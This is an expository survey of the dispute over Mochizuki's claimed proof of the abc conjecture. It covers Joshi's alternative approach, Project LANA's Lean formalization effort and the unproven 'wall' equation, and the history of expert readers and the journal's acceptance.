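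On this common scale, the structures differ in the size of p. If p has size 1/p in the standard field, it has size 1/p^λ in another, for some number λ. Raising all sizes in C_p to the power λ would also produce this exponent, but Joshi regards that as trivial. In his construction, the exponent comes with a field that no rescaling turns into C_p. The local parameter q of an elliptic curve also changes size from one structure to another, and Joshi (2023), in *Construction of Arithmetic Teichmuller spaces II*, treats it as a function on the space of structures.

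The FAQ has a simpler example, which uses power series in a variable T. It starts with the curve y² = x(x − 1)(x − T) and replaces T by √T to get a second curve. This substitution is an isomorphism from the field of series in T to the field of series in √T, so the two curves are isomorphic over isomorphic fields. But they differ when both are considered over one larger field that contains T and √T, because the parameter q of the first curve has exponent 2 in T and that of the second has exponent 1.

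Joshi describes the proof strategy as bounding q for one curve by collecting the values of q for many variants of the curve and bounding the whole collection. Any upper bound on the collection also applies to the original curve, and the collection may be easier to measure because it has more symmetry. But adding variants can also make the collection much larger, so a useful bound needs a separate argument.

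### From the structures to abc

For a number field, Joshi chooses a structure at every prime and calls the result an "arithmeticoid". The primes are related by the product formula, in which the ordinary size of a nonzero rational number multiplied by all its p-adic sizes equals 1. For 12, this is 12 · ¼ · ⅓ = 1. If the 2-adic sizes are squared, the product becomes 12 · 1/16 · ⅓ = ¼, and the factors need different weights to give 1 again. Each arithmeticoid therefore has its own version of the formula.

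Mochizuki's log-link becomes a map from the space of arithmeticoids to itself, which Joshi calls the global Frobenius. At every prime p, it changes the scale by dividing the exponent by p. For Reyssat's curve, q has size 3^(−20) at the prime 3, and one application of the map makes this 3^(−20/3). Joshi (2025), in *Construction of Arithmetic Teichmuller Spaces IV*, suggests that this is why the radical appears in the abc conjecture, since repeating the map removes powers of each prime. This explanation is incomplete, because repetition takes the exponent at 3 from 20 to 6.7, 2.2, 0.74 and on towards 0, and the map alone gives no reason to stop at 1. Joshi also says that one cannot directly bound the heights that arise from repeating the map, and that they may have no finite bound.

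Joshi's version of the Θ-link is a tuple of structures, one for each label j, with scaling factors j². He gathers the values of q from many such tuples into a set, Θ, which takes the place of the output of Theorem 3.11. The proof then needs lower and upper bounds on the volume of this set. The lower bound is his form of Corollary 3.12, which he claims to prove in *Construction of Arithmetic Teichmuller Spaces III* (2024). The upper bound follows a calculation in Mochizuki's fourth paper.

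*Some comments on the local/global arguments raised by Mochizuki and Scholze*, Joshi's May 2024 reply to critics, shows how the two bounds combine. Let X ≤ Y be the inequality from which abc follows. With signs simplified, the logarithm of the volume is at least some positive number A and at most C·A, where C = 1 + Y − X. Hence A ≤ C·A, so C is at least 1 and X ≤ Y. The argument is valid only if both bounds hold for the same set, and Joshi has two versions of Θ. He has a direct proof of the lower bound for the version he considers more natural, but he finds the upper bound difficult. His proof of abc uses the other version, which is closer to Mochizuki's and for which he claims both bounds.

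### The objection from single primes

Scholze objected on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians. According to Joshi, Scholze argued that one cannot compute the volume of Θ prime by prime, and that the lower bound may exceed the upper bound at some primes.

Reyssat's curve shows why this matters. One can split both of the quantities that Szpiro's conjecture compares into contributions from each prime.

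| Prime | Contribution to deg(q)/6 | Contribution to log N |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| 23 | 5.2 | 3.1 |
| 109 | 1.6 | 4.7 |
| Total | 10.5 | 8.9 |

The first column is larger at 3 and at 23, and the surplus at 109 makes up for much of the difference. No bound of this type can hold at each prime separately, because the exponent of 3 in q can be arbitrarily large while the contribution of 3 to the conductor stays at log 3. So a proof has to allow one prime to compensate for another.

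Joshi agrees that the inequalities at single primes can fail, which he calls "a feature of the theory", and says he claims only the inequality between the totals. This is hard to reconcile with his description of both his bounds as local calculations, meaning that each is done prime by prime. If the log-volume at the prime 3 is at least 5 and at most z, then z is at least 5. In the same way, a lower bound and an upper bound that both hold at every prime give the inequality at every prime, which Joshi accepts is false for many curves. At least one of his bounds must therefore depend on an argument that combines different primes.

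Joshi's May 2024 reply mentions two possible ingredients, the product formula and an action of the number field's nonzero elements on the space of arithmeticoids. He admits that he had been "a bit lax" in explaining the role of the action. In the FAQ he goes further, saying that the first version of his fourth paper, from March 2024, missed a use of the global Frobenius "at a critical juncture". He says the current versions correct this. But he builds the global Frobenius from a separate Frobenius map at each prime. Changing the scale at all primes at once does not by itself let a surplus at 109 offset a deficit at 3, so a referee would need to find the step where that happens.

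### Claims, replies and revisions

Joshi spent a sabbatical with Mochizuki in Kyoto in the spring of 2018, and the two discussed IUT until 2020. He says that Mochizuki stopped answering him after he released a preprint on these structures that October. The fourth paper appeared in March 2024, and Mochizuki responded that month with a report on the whole series. Woit (2024), in *A Report From Mochizuki*, quotes him as calling Joshi "profoundly ignorant" of IUT and denying that the preprints have "any meaningful mathematical content whatsoever".

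According to Joshi, Mochizuki also claimed to have counterexamples. Joshi replied that any counterexample to his work would refute Mochizuki's fourth paper too, because his work follows IUT so closely. This argument holds only if the translation between the theories is faithful, which Mochizuki denies. Joshi acknowledged that his main constructions might instead need "some minor corrections".

Joshi's confidence has varied. In March 2024 he presented the proof as complete, and in June he wrote that he was "currently neutral on the matter of the abc-conjecture". By March 2025, after revising the papers, he concluded that abc "stands established" by his work and Mochizuki's combined, and that every mathematical assertion in Scholze and Stix's report is incorrect. But the February 2025 version of the fourth paper is subtitled "Preliminary version for comments", and in it he calls the paper "still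 a work in progress".

Joshi also talked with Scholze in June 2024. He reports that they agreed on one point, that Mochizuki should have put geometric and arithmetic objects first, and shown that they exist, instead of emphasising groups. This is a criticism of how Mochizuki presented IUT, and Scholze could accept it without accepting Joshi's proof.

No expert other than Joshi is known to have accepted the proof. Woit (2025), in *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)*, wrote that all the experts he had asked were pessimistic about it, and that he hoped a reputable journal would find referees to review it. In a letter to Woit that November, Joshi complained that these experts were anonymous and offered no mathematical arguments. He said that he had sent the revised papers to Mochizuki and Scholze in October 2024 and had received no objections since. His complaint about anonymous criticism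 is fair, but silence from two people who had already rejected the approach is weak evidence that the revision works. He also wrote that his papers "will be fully verifiable by Lean". A Lean proof of his lower bound would be much better evidence. As of November 2025 he stood by the papers and had not withdrawn any that the proof depends on.

Joshi tried to mediate by settling whether distinct structures exist. He says that Scholze accepted the early theorem behind them, but that neither Scholze nor Mochizuki changed his mind about IUT. This suggests that the existence of such structures was not the only difficulty. Joshi also says that he and many others have checked Mochizuki's calculation of the upper bound on the volume, so the remaining obstacle is the lower bound, Corollary 3.12. Even with many well-defined structures, one still has to compare the values of q measured in them.

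Joshi compares these values in two ways. He can lift them to a common ring, but the lifts are not unique. He can also follow Mochizuki and compare them through Galois cohomology, which records how Galois groups act on roots. The cohomology groups of two structures have no preferred isomorphism between them, so he has to collect the results of all the allowed isomorphisms. With either method, Joshi has the same problem as Mochizuki with the size of the indeterminacies.

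### Assuming the corollary

Taylor Dupuy and Anton Hilado treated Corollary 3.12 as a hypothesis and worked out what follows from it. In *Probabilistic Szpiro, Baby Szpiro, and Explicit Szpiro from Mochizuki’s Corollary 3.12* (2020), they use explicit formulas for the three indeterminacies, which they had worked out in a companion paper, to derive several inequalities of Szpiro's type, including one with explicit numerical constants. Their results are strictly weaker than the corresponding theorem in Mochizuki's fourth paper.

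"Probabilistic" refers to a way of organising averages. Over a number field, several primes can lie above one ordinary prime p. Dupuy and Hilado give each of them a probability equal to its local degree divided by the degree of the number field. In the field generated by i, the prime 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i), and each factor has probability ½. The prime 3 does not factor, so it has probability 1. The probabilities above any p add up to 1 because the local degrees add up to the degree of the field. Dupuy and Hilado can then write the quantities in the corollary as expected values, which are easier to follow than Mochizuki's notation.

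Mochizuki and colleagues state their explicit inequalities as theorems, whereas Dupuy and Hilado's are conditional on the corollary. A number theorist can therefore check Dupuy and Hilado's derivation without taking a side on IUT. If the derivation is correct, the corollary implies a bound of Szpiro's type, and any objection has to be to the corollary itself. Because the constants are explicit, a single elliptic curve that satisfied all the conditions but violated the final bound would then refute the corollary as Dupuy and Hilado state it.

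Even if every curve satisfied Dupuy and Hilado's bounds, that would not prove Corollary 3.12, because true conclusions can follow from false premises. For example, adding the false equations 1 = 2 and 2 = 1 gives 3 = 3, which is true. The corollary might still be false, or true for reasons that are not in Mochizuki's argument.

James Douglas Boyd, who interviewed Mochizuki at length in 2025, would rather set abc aside. In the comments under Woit's post, Boyd says he shares Scholze and Stix's concerns about the Θ-link but hopes specialists can extract the methods for recovering fields and curves from groups and develop them separately. Some anabelian geometers are already interested in this. Boyd adds that Mochizuki has said on the record that he is not particularly interested in abc.

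## The LANA Project's attempt to state and check the disputed step

Dupuy and Hilado assumed Corollary 3.12 and worked forward from it. Project LANA aims to write out the step before it, from Theorem 3.11 to the corollary, in enough detail for Lean to check. After more than a year of discussions, its members have reduced the difficulty to one equation between two maps, which they have not been able to prove.

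### The members and their backers

The project grew out of an earlier one that Scholze had prompted. In December 2020 he challenged Lean users to check a difficult theorem from his recent work. Johan Commelin of Utrecht University and Adam Topaz of the University of Alberta led the team that completed the check in July 2022. Fumiharu Kato, then at Tokyo Institute of Technology, heard about it in lectures by Commelin, and in autumn 2023 he began to consider using Lean to examine the IUT controversy.

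People had already asked Commelin whether Lean should be used in this way. In ZEN Mathematics Center's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026), which collects the members' statements, he recalls answering "only if Japanese experts on the theory took part". Kiran Kedlaya joined in April 2024. Kato also persuaded Yuichiro Hoshi, who had taken part in the 2018 discussions alongside Mochizuki, to become an active member that December. These five core members work with about seven students and postdocs. They kept the project secret until the ZEN Mathematics Center, which Kato directs, announced it on 31 March 2026 (ZEN Mathematics Center, 2026).

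LANA stands for "Lean for ANAbelian geometry". Besides examining IUT, the members are building a Lean library for anabelian geometry, starting with basic material such as fundamental groups. Other mathematicians could use the library whether or not IUT is correct.

Kato says his policy is to favour neither side. The core team includes one of the theory's main defenders but neither Scholze nor Stix. In 2018 Kedlaya told Quanta Magazine that Scholze and Stix had found a way in which the argument cannot work. He now says that the apparent inconsistency came from a miscommunication, and that he considered the status of IUT unresolved when he joined. If LANA reaches a positive conclusion, he is prepared to "expend social capital" to bring it to other arithmetic geometers.

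LANA's funding is also not ideal for a neutral inquiry, because one of its sponsors, Nobuo Kawakami, offered a million dollars for a published flaw in the theory. Two educational institutes connected with the Japanese company Dwango also funded LANA, and one of them is the parent organisation of ZEN University, to which Kato's institute belongs. There is no sign that Kawakami has influenced the results, though, since LANA has not endorsed the proof and has publicly described what it finds missing.

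In writing their report, the members often quoted Mochizuki's published papers word for word, because a paraphrase might have taken sides.

### Five meetings and one "wall"

Much of the work took place at five "bootcamps". At the first, in Kamakura and Zushi in February 2025, the members went through the outline of the step and got stuck at a point they later named the "wall". The argument moves the pilot to the theta side and then compares it with the original q-pilot. The members could not tell in what sense this comparison was legitimate or which ambiguities it allowed. They also could not tell whether they had misunderstood the paper or the paper lacked an argument.

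In May they met in Kelowna, Canada, and studied the Hodge theaters, the properties of the theta function that the algorithm uses, and the containers made from log-shells. At the July meeting in Tokyo, the obstacle began to look like a question of whether a diagram commutes or, equivalently, whether a certain isomorphism is the identity. In November, in Zaandam in the Netherlands, they examined new explanations from Mochizuki and decided to use rough Lean code as a common language.

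Before the fifth meeting, held in San Diego from 16 to 20 February 2026, Topaz and Kato sent Hoshi questions. They asked how the multiradial algorithm's input and output objects are related, and what it means for an isomorphism to be "essentially the identity". They also asked why the q-pilot should be among the possibilities that the algorithm's ambiguities allow. By the end of the week, the members had confirmed that the difficulty lay mainly in the question about the diagram. They also concluded that, as far as they understood the papers, a proof of this point "is not fully written".

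Mochizuki has said that the week in 2018 was too short, and that real progress in understanding IUT takes months of discussion. LANA's members had those months in these meetings, with Mochizuki's close colleague as their teacher, and some of them now understand the theory well. Yet Hoshi wrote in March 2026 that he had not fully fulfilled his role, because many members still felt there was "some insurmountable wall". Lack of time therefore can't be the whole explanation for the dispute, though the members acknowledge that they may still be missing something.

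### Two maps between the same two lines

In its interim report of July 2026, LANA states the disputed step as an equation. The equation concerns the package of data that the Θ-link matches, which consists of a unit part and a value part. LANA uses a simplified version of this package, which it calls a basic prime strip. Each basic prime strip gives rise to two copies of the real line.

The first line, R^val, is the value part itself, a real line with the pilot marked on it. The second, R^ss, comes from the unit part. The logarithm turns the units into log-shells, the log-shells form a container, and regions in the container have volumes. If one treats any two regions of equal volume as the same, what remains is a line of possible log-volumes. (The letters "ss" stand for "semi-simplification", Mochizuki's term.)

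Matching positions on one line with positions on the other requires an isomorphism from R^val to R^ss, which the package alone does not determine. Since both lines are one-dimensional, where the isomorphism sends the pilot determines the rest of it. LANA considers two ways of deciding where the pilot goes.

The first map, η_q, is available when the package comes from the q-pilot of a Hodge theater. That theater has a ring structure, so one can take the ring of integers at each bad prime and multiply it by the 2ℓ-th root of q. η_q sends the pilot to the log-volume of the resulting region, which is about −4.5 for Reyssat's curve with ℓ = 7.

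The second map, η_S^anab, does not use the package's origin. One identifies the package with the Θ-pilot package of some Hodge theater and runs the multiradial algorithm, which reconstructs the theta values by anabelian methods and lets them act on the container by multiplication. To get a volume, one chooses a region S for them to act on, and the map sends the pilot to the log-volume of S after this action. In the example, the theta values lower every log-volume by 20.9, so if S has log-volume s, the pilot goes to s − 20.9.

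LANA would like to show that for some suitable S

η_q = η_S^anab.

For Reyssat's curve, this means that −4.5 = s − 20.9, so S must have a log-volume of 16.4.

In ordinary arithmetic, S would be the ring of integers, which has log-volume 0. The equation is then false, because one map sends the pilot to −4.5 and the other sends it to −20.9. Going back along η_q and then forward along η_S^anab multiplies every number by 14/3, the same factor Scholze and Stix found going around their hexagon. If the equation held, the round trip would multiply by 1, so the members also describe the wall as the question of whether an isomorphism is the identity.

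But the ring of integers is not available across the Θ-link, and the three indeterminacies leave more than one candidate for S. Each candidate gives its own map η_S^anab, and the equation means that η_q is one of these maps.

Corollary 3.12 would then follow quickly. If a suitable S exists, the theta values act on it to give a region with the same log-volume as the q-pilot, −|log(q)|. This region is also one of the possible positions of the Θ-pilot, so it lies inside the hull that contains them all. The hull has log-volume −|log(Θ)|, and a region cannot have a larger volume than one that contains it, so −|log(q)| ≤ −|log(Θ)|. LANA believes that a proof of the equation would yield the corollary and, with it, the abc conjecture.

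The word "suitable" matters because, if any region inside the container were allowed, an S of log-volume 16.4 would exist exactly when the container is at least that large. The corollary is supposed to establish that the container is large enough compared with q, so choosing S by its size alone assumes the conclusion. A proof has to obtain S from the constructions and then show that it has the right size. LANA does not list the conditions that make S suitable, so part of the problem still needs a precise statement.

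LANA also notes that the algorithm of Theorem 3.11 seems to use only the unit part of the package, so the value part, which contains the pilot, seems to have no effect on the result. This makes it hard to see why the output should include the size of the q-pilot in particular. Mochizuki's answer involves a property he calls simultaneous holomorphic expressibility. As LANA understands it, the right-hand ring structure survives while the algorithm runs, which may allow the value part to influence the output. The members are still discussing how to reconcile the two points.

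### LANA's view of the hexagon

LANA and Mochizuki both agree with Scholze and Stix that the hexagon does not commute, and that any factor large enough to make it commute would leave the inequality useless. LANA disagrees with Scholze and Stix about whether the proof has to go round the hexagon.

Scholze and Stix look for a common scale on which to compare a pilot on the left of the Θ-link with a pilot on the right. In the account given by LANA's members, the numbers compared at the end both belong to objects on the right, the q-pilot and the hull. They understand the Θ-link as relating the inputs of two constructions, not as converting a size on one side into a size on the other. LANA therefore concludes that the failure of the hexagon does not by itself show that the intended proof is defective.

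Scholze and Stix also inferred that the "blurring" would have to be by a factor of order ℓ². LANA replies that this follows only if the proof needs to make the hexagon commute. In LANA's interpretation, the indeterminacies create ambiguity in the choice of S rather than acting on the real numbers in the corollary. The question is then how large S is allowed to be, and LANA warns that the indeterminacies must be managed carefully to keep the hull small enough for a useful inequality.

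Another complication is that Mochizuki calculates the hull's volume at each prime separately, while LANA says that the effects of the indeterminacies cannot be detected at single primes. LANA considers this reasonable, because the final inequality does not concern single primes either. A proof of the equation would therefore have to show where it combines the different primes. Joshi's critics ask the same about his bounds.

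If LANA's reading of the proof is right, the strategy is not contradictory from the outset, which answers part of Scholze and Stix's case. But when Dupuy proposed cutting the hexagon in 2020, Scholze replied that Mochizuki would still have to bring the theta values back into the argument. LANA's equation specifies what bringing them back would have to achieve, but LANA has no proof of it. The members say only that the equation is "not manifestly false", which is a weak endorsement, although the hexagon is manifestly false because it requires 4.5 to equal 20.9.

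Many of LANA's members think that the original paper contains no proof that one could formalize, but they did not reach complete consensus, and the report does not name those who disagree. LANA takes no position on whether the step can be repaired or how difficult that would be, but Scholze and Stix wrote that small modifications would not be enough.

The summary in ZEN Mathematics Center's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), published with the interim report, says that Mochizuki's papers do not clearly explain why the two calculations of the q-pilot's log-volume are "tautologically equivalent", or how one of the algorithm's several possible outputs is identified with the data that the input determines. As of July 2026, LANA was still suspending judgment on whether there is a real gap or its members have not understood the theory deeply enough.

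If two calculations are tautologically equivalent, writing down why should be one of the easier parts of a formalization. Commelin and Topaz are among the most experienced people at formalization, and Hoshi is an expert in the theory. Their failure to write down the reason is good evidence that the step is not a tautology as it stands in the papers, but much weaker evidence about whether the inequality is true.

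A weakness of LANA's work is that it simplifies the theory heavily. The members treat many of the prerequisites as black boxes and compress hundreds or thousands of pages of argument into a few dozen. Mochizuki rejected Scholze and Stix's simplified theory on the grounds that it was not his, and he could say the same of LANA's. But in his April 2026 report on Lean, he uses LANA's term "basic prime-strip" for the corresponding object in his papers, so he seems to accept this simplification, at least for explaining the last step.

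### Mochizuki's own work in Lean

Mochizuki became interested in Lean through LANA. In July 2025 he took part online in a conference that Kato's institute held in Tokyo, and soon afterwards he wrote to Topaz. By October he was describing formalizing IUT as an important goal. In the report he published that month, he also wrote that he hoped language models connected to Lean would one day write accurate accounts of formalized mathematics, which might spare him the work of rebutting articles he considers wrong.

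Mochizuki's group works independently of LANA, although Hoshi belongs to both. LANA's aim is to find out whether the argument is correct. Mochizuki considers its correctness settled and its logic simple, and he wants to use Lean mainly as a way to communicate.

He describes a vicious circle. When he tells other mathematicians that the disputed part is elementary, they find it inconceivable that abc could follow from something so simple. He then tells them to study the papers in detail, but they are unwilling to do so until a clear summary has convinced them that the theory is correct. He argues that a Lean file could break this circle because a machine can check it in a fraction of a second, whatever anyone thinks of the author.

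That is a good reason to formalize the theory, but the file will persuade a sceptic only if it proves the disputed step rather than assuming it.

Mochizuki divides the work into five stages:

1. the passage from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12;
2. the proof of Theorem 3.11, taking the first two IUT papers for granted;
3. the first two papers, taking earlier results for granted;
4. those earlier results, from 17 papers that he lists;
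5. the numerical estimates, including those of the fourth IUT paper.

In April 2026 his group was near the beginning of the first stage. He expects the group will have to write the code for the first two stages itself. Other groups could do most of the rest, perhaps with software that translates proofs into Lean automatically.

An early obstacle was how to formalize IUT's "algorithms", which construct one kind of mathematical object from another by an explicit set-theoretic formula. Mochizuki at first thought he would need a general formal treatment of such formulas, and was surprised that Lean's main library, Mathlib, lacked one. After consulting Lean experts, he decided that Lean's ordinary tools would probably be enough for the first two stages.

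He splits the first stage into four parts. The first expresses the multiradial algorithm as a procedure that starts from a basic prime strip glued to the left-hand column of Hodge theaters. In the second, he argues that, up to the indeterminacies, the strip and the column's étale-like data, which are groups of symmetries, are enough for the procedure without the rest of the column. The third adds the hull and the determinant. The fourth, which he labels "3.11.5 ⇒ 3.12", applies the combined procedure to one input, the q-pilot. The existing code covers only this fourth part. In April his group was still writing code for the second and third.

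If the procedure works for every strip with the right étale-like data, it can legitimately be applied to the q-pilot's strip, where it produces a hull with some log-volume. But the corollary also includes the claim that this log-volume is at least as large as the q-pilot's own, and LANA's equation is meant to supply that connection. Mochizuki relies here on the property he calls the input prime-strip link. Judging the code would require knowing whether it derives that property in a strong enough form or assumes it.

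After the San Diego meeting, Topaz wrote a Lean skeleton of the logic leading up to the wall and shared it with Mochizuki's group. The group used it to write rough code meant to fill the gap, and went through the code with Topaz online. In April, Mochizuki wrote, apparently of the same code, that it had recorded the logic of the final portion of IUT "in a nonnegatable fashion". LANA welcomed the exchange but wrote in July that the code still contained many black boxes, was not a complete formal proof, and had not got past the wall.

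### What code with black boxes verifies

Both descriptions can be accurate. A black box is an object or statement that a Lean file uses without constructing or proving it. The author may mark it with "sorry", declare it as an axiom, or make it a hypothesis of the theorem. Lean checks that the conclusion follows from the black boxes.

In Mochizuki's example with the numbers A and B, a Lean file could assume his definition, −2B = −A, and his theorem, −2B ≤ −2A + 1, and derive A ≤ 1. Lean would accept the file because the deduction is valid, but that would not show whether the theorem is true.

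The value of such a file therefore depends on what its black boxes assume. If one of them states that the algorithm's output always includes the log-volume of its input, Corollary 3.12 follows almost immediately, but the file has assumed the disputed step. A black box can also be too weak, for example if the input prime-strip link asserts only that an isomorphism exists. The black boxes might also contradict one another, in which case Lean will accept a proof of anything. One protection is to construct an example that satisfies all the assumptions at once.

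Lean has a command that lists the axioms a theorem depends on, and any use of sorry appears in that list. The theorem's hypotheses do not appear there, so a reader has to look for them in the statement and in the definitions it uses. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such claims, advises readers to run some tests before relying on AI-generated Lean code.

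Even so, a skeleton full of black boxes is useful in this dispute because it shows exactly which statements still need a proof. It also forces its author to be explicit about how copies of the real line are related. Mochizuki can use as many labelled copies as he wants in Lean, but Lean rejects an equation between numbers on different copies unless the author supplies a map between them, which Scholze and Stix can then inspect.

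LANA illustrates this with permutation groups. In Mathlib, the group of permutations of n objects comes with its action on them. To treat it as an abstract group, one has to define a copy and give it only the multiplication. Anyone reading the code can then see where the action is forgotten and which information is still available.

Outside mathematicians have not yet been able to examine the code in this way. In the introduction to its report, LANA refers to Lean code that it released on 17 July 2026, but a little further on it says it decided not to publish the code with the interim report. The second statement is almost certainly correct. The institute's announcement mentions only the report, and the download page, ZEN Mathematics Center's *Project LANA* (2026), links to a single PDF. LANA originally intended the report to serve also as a manual for the code, so the first statement is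 probably left over from an earlier draft. Mochizuki wrote in April that his group's code needed more detail before it was suitable for the general public.

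## Readers, referees and the journal: why ordinary review settled nothing

Before mathematicians began using Lean to examine the dispute in 2025, they relied on the ordinary ways of checking a proof, which are reading it, questioning its author and waiting for a journal's referees. By the end of 2015 several good readers had independently got stuck at Corollary 3.12, but none of them said so publicly for another two years. The journal later accepted the papers despite Scholze and Stix's objection.

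### The first readers

Mochizuki put the papers on his web page on 30 August 2012 without announcing them. According to Scientific American's *Math Mystery*, the first to notice was probably his RIMS colleague Akio Tamagawa, who e-mailed the news to Ivan Fesenko the same day. Number theorists elsewhere started reading enthusiastically, but most soon gave up. Jordan Ellenberg of the University of Wisconsin–Madison wrote on his blog that it was like reading "a paper from the future, or from outer space".

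The length of the papers was part of the problem. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, described the task in a December 2017 blog post, *Latest on abc*. The statement of Theorem 3.11, in the third paper, fills five and a half pages, and its proof is essentially a claim that everything follows from the definitions and the cited references. To learn the definitions well enough to check that claim, a reader has to work through the first two papers and 125 pages of the third, nearly 500 pages in all.

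Those pages also depend on earlier work. Brian Conrad, an arithmetic geometer at Stanford University, explained the difficulty in *Notes on the Oxford IUT workshop by Brian Conrad* (2015). A reader soon meets the word "Frobenioid", Mochizuki's name for a structure that records the coverings and line bundles of a geometric object but leaves out much of the object itself. Two earlier papers define it. Much of their motivation comes from a still earlier theory, but the final argument uses neither that theory nor most of the general theory of Frobenioids. Mochizuki had posted a short note saying how little of the general theory he used, but someone working alone could easily miss the note. Even the parts he does use rely on notation from the rest.

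Mistakes in a general argument often show up when someone tries it on an easy example, but readers of Mochizuki's proof had none to try. Wiles's method for Fermat's Last Theorem gave striking results even for restricted classes of elliptic curves. When participants at the 2015 Oxford workshop asked Mochizuki for something similar, he answered that his approach seemed to be "all or nothing" and that, as far as he knew, a weakened version would give no inequality at all. The method also can't be applied directly over the rational numbers, because the curves it uses must have special properties, which they usually acquire only over a large number field.

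Mochizuki declined all invitations to lecture abroad. Gerd Faltings, his doctoral supervisor, was among those who openly criticised him for not explaining his ideas better. Science News' *A theorem in limbo shows that QED is not the last word*, written six months after the release, says that modern proofs are often so complex that their authors have to persuade people in person. Conrad, however, describes Mochizuki as very receptive to questions by e-mail and to visitors in Kyoto.

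None of these obstacles is unusual on its own. Conrad compares IUT with Scholze's theory of perfectoid spaces, whose complete foundations Conrad calls "staggeringly large". Soon after Scholze announced that theory, surveys and lectures got to the point in a reasonable time. Surveys of IUT existed too, but most of the people Conrad had spoken to found them as hard to follow as the papers.

### The Oxford workshop

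After meetings at RIMS and in Beijing, the Clay Mathematics Institute and Oxford's Mathematical Institute held a workshop from 7 to 11 December 2015. Faltings, Wiles, Stix and Kedlaya attended. The organisers wanted to help arithmetic geometers understand some of the main ideas and did not ask anyone to judge the proof. The programme in the *Extended Proceedings of Oxford (CMI and C&S) workshop on IUT theory* (2021) opens with a foreword by Fesenko, followed by Shou-Wu Zhang's lecture on a Bogomolov-inspired proof of the geometric version of Szpiro's inequality. It lists a two-hour Skype session with Mochizuki on the second morning.

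The first three days mostly covered work from before IUT and went fairly well. Conrad considered Kedlaya's two lectures on the theta function the most important. They explained how to use groups of symmetries to encode the exponent of p in the local parameter q, up to a controlled error. This is conventional mathematics, and it left Conrad convinced that there were substantial ideas behind IUT. It was still unclear how to get from that encoding to an inequality like Szpiro's.

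The last two days were supposed to explain this. Conrad writes that everyone without previous experience of IUT "got totally lost". Speakers kept asking the audience to consider two isomorphic objects, or two copies of one category with different labels. The audience asked for an interesting example with a visible bearing on Szpiro's conjecture, and eventually speakers replied that they had already given examples. The interruptions put the lectures behind schedule, so the speakers went faster, and even fewer people could follow. Some speakers also listed the hours supporters had spent learning the theory and lecturing on it to one another, which Conrad considered irrelevant to whether it is correct.

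The audience had encountered the question of copies more than two years before Scholze and Stix discussed it with Mochizuki in Kyoto. But Conrad did not take the confusion as evidence against the proof. He praised Hoshi, who could correct any speaker's mistakes immediately and sincerely tried to answer questions. Conrad concluded that the people who understood IUT now had the main responsibility for explaining it.

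Woit followed the week from a distance in his post *White Smoke Over Oxford?*, growing hopeful after the third day and pessimistic after the fourth. *Meeting of math minds fails to clear up ABC conjecture proof* (2015), a Phys.org news story, reported that some attendees were relieved that people now had at least some grasp of the overall concepts, while others thought the meeting had added little.

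Within days of publishing his account, Conrad received unsolicited e-mails from three mathematicians, one of them Scholze. According to Quanta Magazine, all three had been able to follow the papers up to the proof of Corollary 3.12. Minhyong Kim of Oxford heard similar concerns from Teruhisa Koshikawa, and Stix also got stuck at that proof.

These readers had learned the vocabulary and got through hundreds of pages, and then they all stopped at the same nine-page proof. If unfamiliar language had been the only difficulty, they would have stopped in different places, most of them early on. An error could have stopped them there, but so could a correct step that was badly explained. Either way, the proof needed a better explanation, and if these readers had said so publicly in early 2016, the discussion might have reached the real issue two years sooner.

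A further workshop took place in Kyoto in July 2016. The organisers call it "fruitful and rewarding" in RIMS's *Brief report on Inter-universal Teichmüller Theory Summit 2016*. Fifteen of the participants had been at Oxford, and seven of the Oxford speakers lectured again. Outsiders had modest expectations by then. In the first half of 2016, 74 forecasters answered Metaculus' *Will Mochizuki's proof of the "abc conjecture" be formally accepted* (2016). They gave a 33 per cent chance that mathematicians would accept the proof by the end of 2017, which did not happen.

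### A theorem in Kyoto

On 16 December 2017 the Japanese newspaper Asahi Shimbun reported that the proof was close to official validation, and many mathematicians took this to mean that PRIMS had accepted the papers. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago called the situation "a complete disaster" on his blog and wrote that abc was now "a theorem in Kyoto but a conjecture everywhere else". Experts who had looked at the papers kept telling him in private that the papers contained a great deal of trivial material followed by a "cliff of unjustified conclusions". Nobody could point to a definite error, so nobody wanted to claim publicly that there was a problem until Scholze commented on Corollary 3.12 under Calegari's post.

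PRIMS told journalists that it had not yet accepted the papers. Readers learned from blog comments and e-mails that Mochizuki had greatly expanded a remark after Corollary 3.12. The remark was supposed to explain how the corollary follows from Theorem 3.11. Conrad had not known about the change and told others who had studied the papers. Mochizuki kept a public list of his changes, but more than five years after the papers' release, experts were still finding out by chance about revisions to the most important passage.

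Fesenko told Quanta Magazine in 2018 that between 12 and 18 mathematicians had studied the proof in depth and believed it was correct. Conrad had written in December 2017 that only people in "Mochizuki's orbit" vouched for it, and that nobody else would do so even off the record. Matthew Emerton, of the University of Chicago, added that none of the experts who claimed to understand the proof had succeeded in explaining it to any of the many who did not.

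A dozen experts would normally be enough, since most published proofs probably have fewer careful readers. But this dozen excluded anyone who got stuck at Corollary 3.12, so they were not a random sample of the people who had studied the papers. If most of them also learned the theory from Mochizuki or his close associates, they may read the disputed step the same way and share any mistake in that reading.

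Mochizuki further restricted who could judge the proof. In one of his reports on the verification of IUT, which Vice quotes, he described every arithmetic geometer outside the handful already involved as "a complete novice with respect to the mathematics surrounding IUTeich" (his abbreviation for the theory). In his view, that disqualified them from giving a definitive judgment. It is reasonable to ask critics to learn the subject first, but he also tends to treat disagreement as a sign that they haven't, so no one who disagrees can count as qualified.

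### The journal's decision

PRIMS accepted the papers on 5 February 2020, about seven and a half years after Mochizuki submitted them. He was the journal's editor-in-chief and works at RIMS, which runs the journal. Two of his RIMS colleagues, Tamagawa and Masaki Kashiwara, announced the decision at a press conference in Kyoto on 3 April. The papers appeared on 5 March 2021.

Scientific American's *Mathematical Proof That Rocked Number Theory Will Be Published*, a reprint of Nature's report on the press conference, gives the journal's account of the conflict of interest. Kashiwara said that Mochizuki had recused himself from the review and had not attended any of the editorial board's meetings about the papers. PRIMS had previously published papers by other board members. Volker Mehrmann, then president of the European Mathematical Society, which publishes the journal for RIMS but doesn't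 control its content, confirmed that this would not break the society's guidelines.

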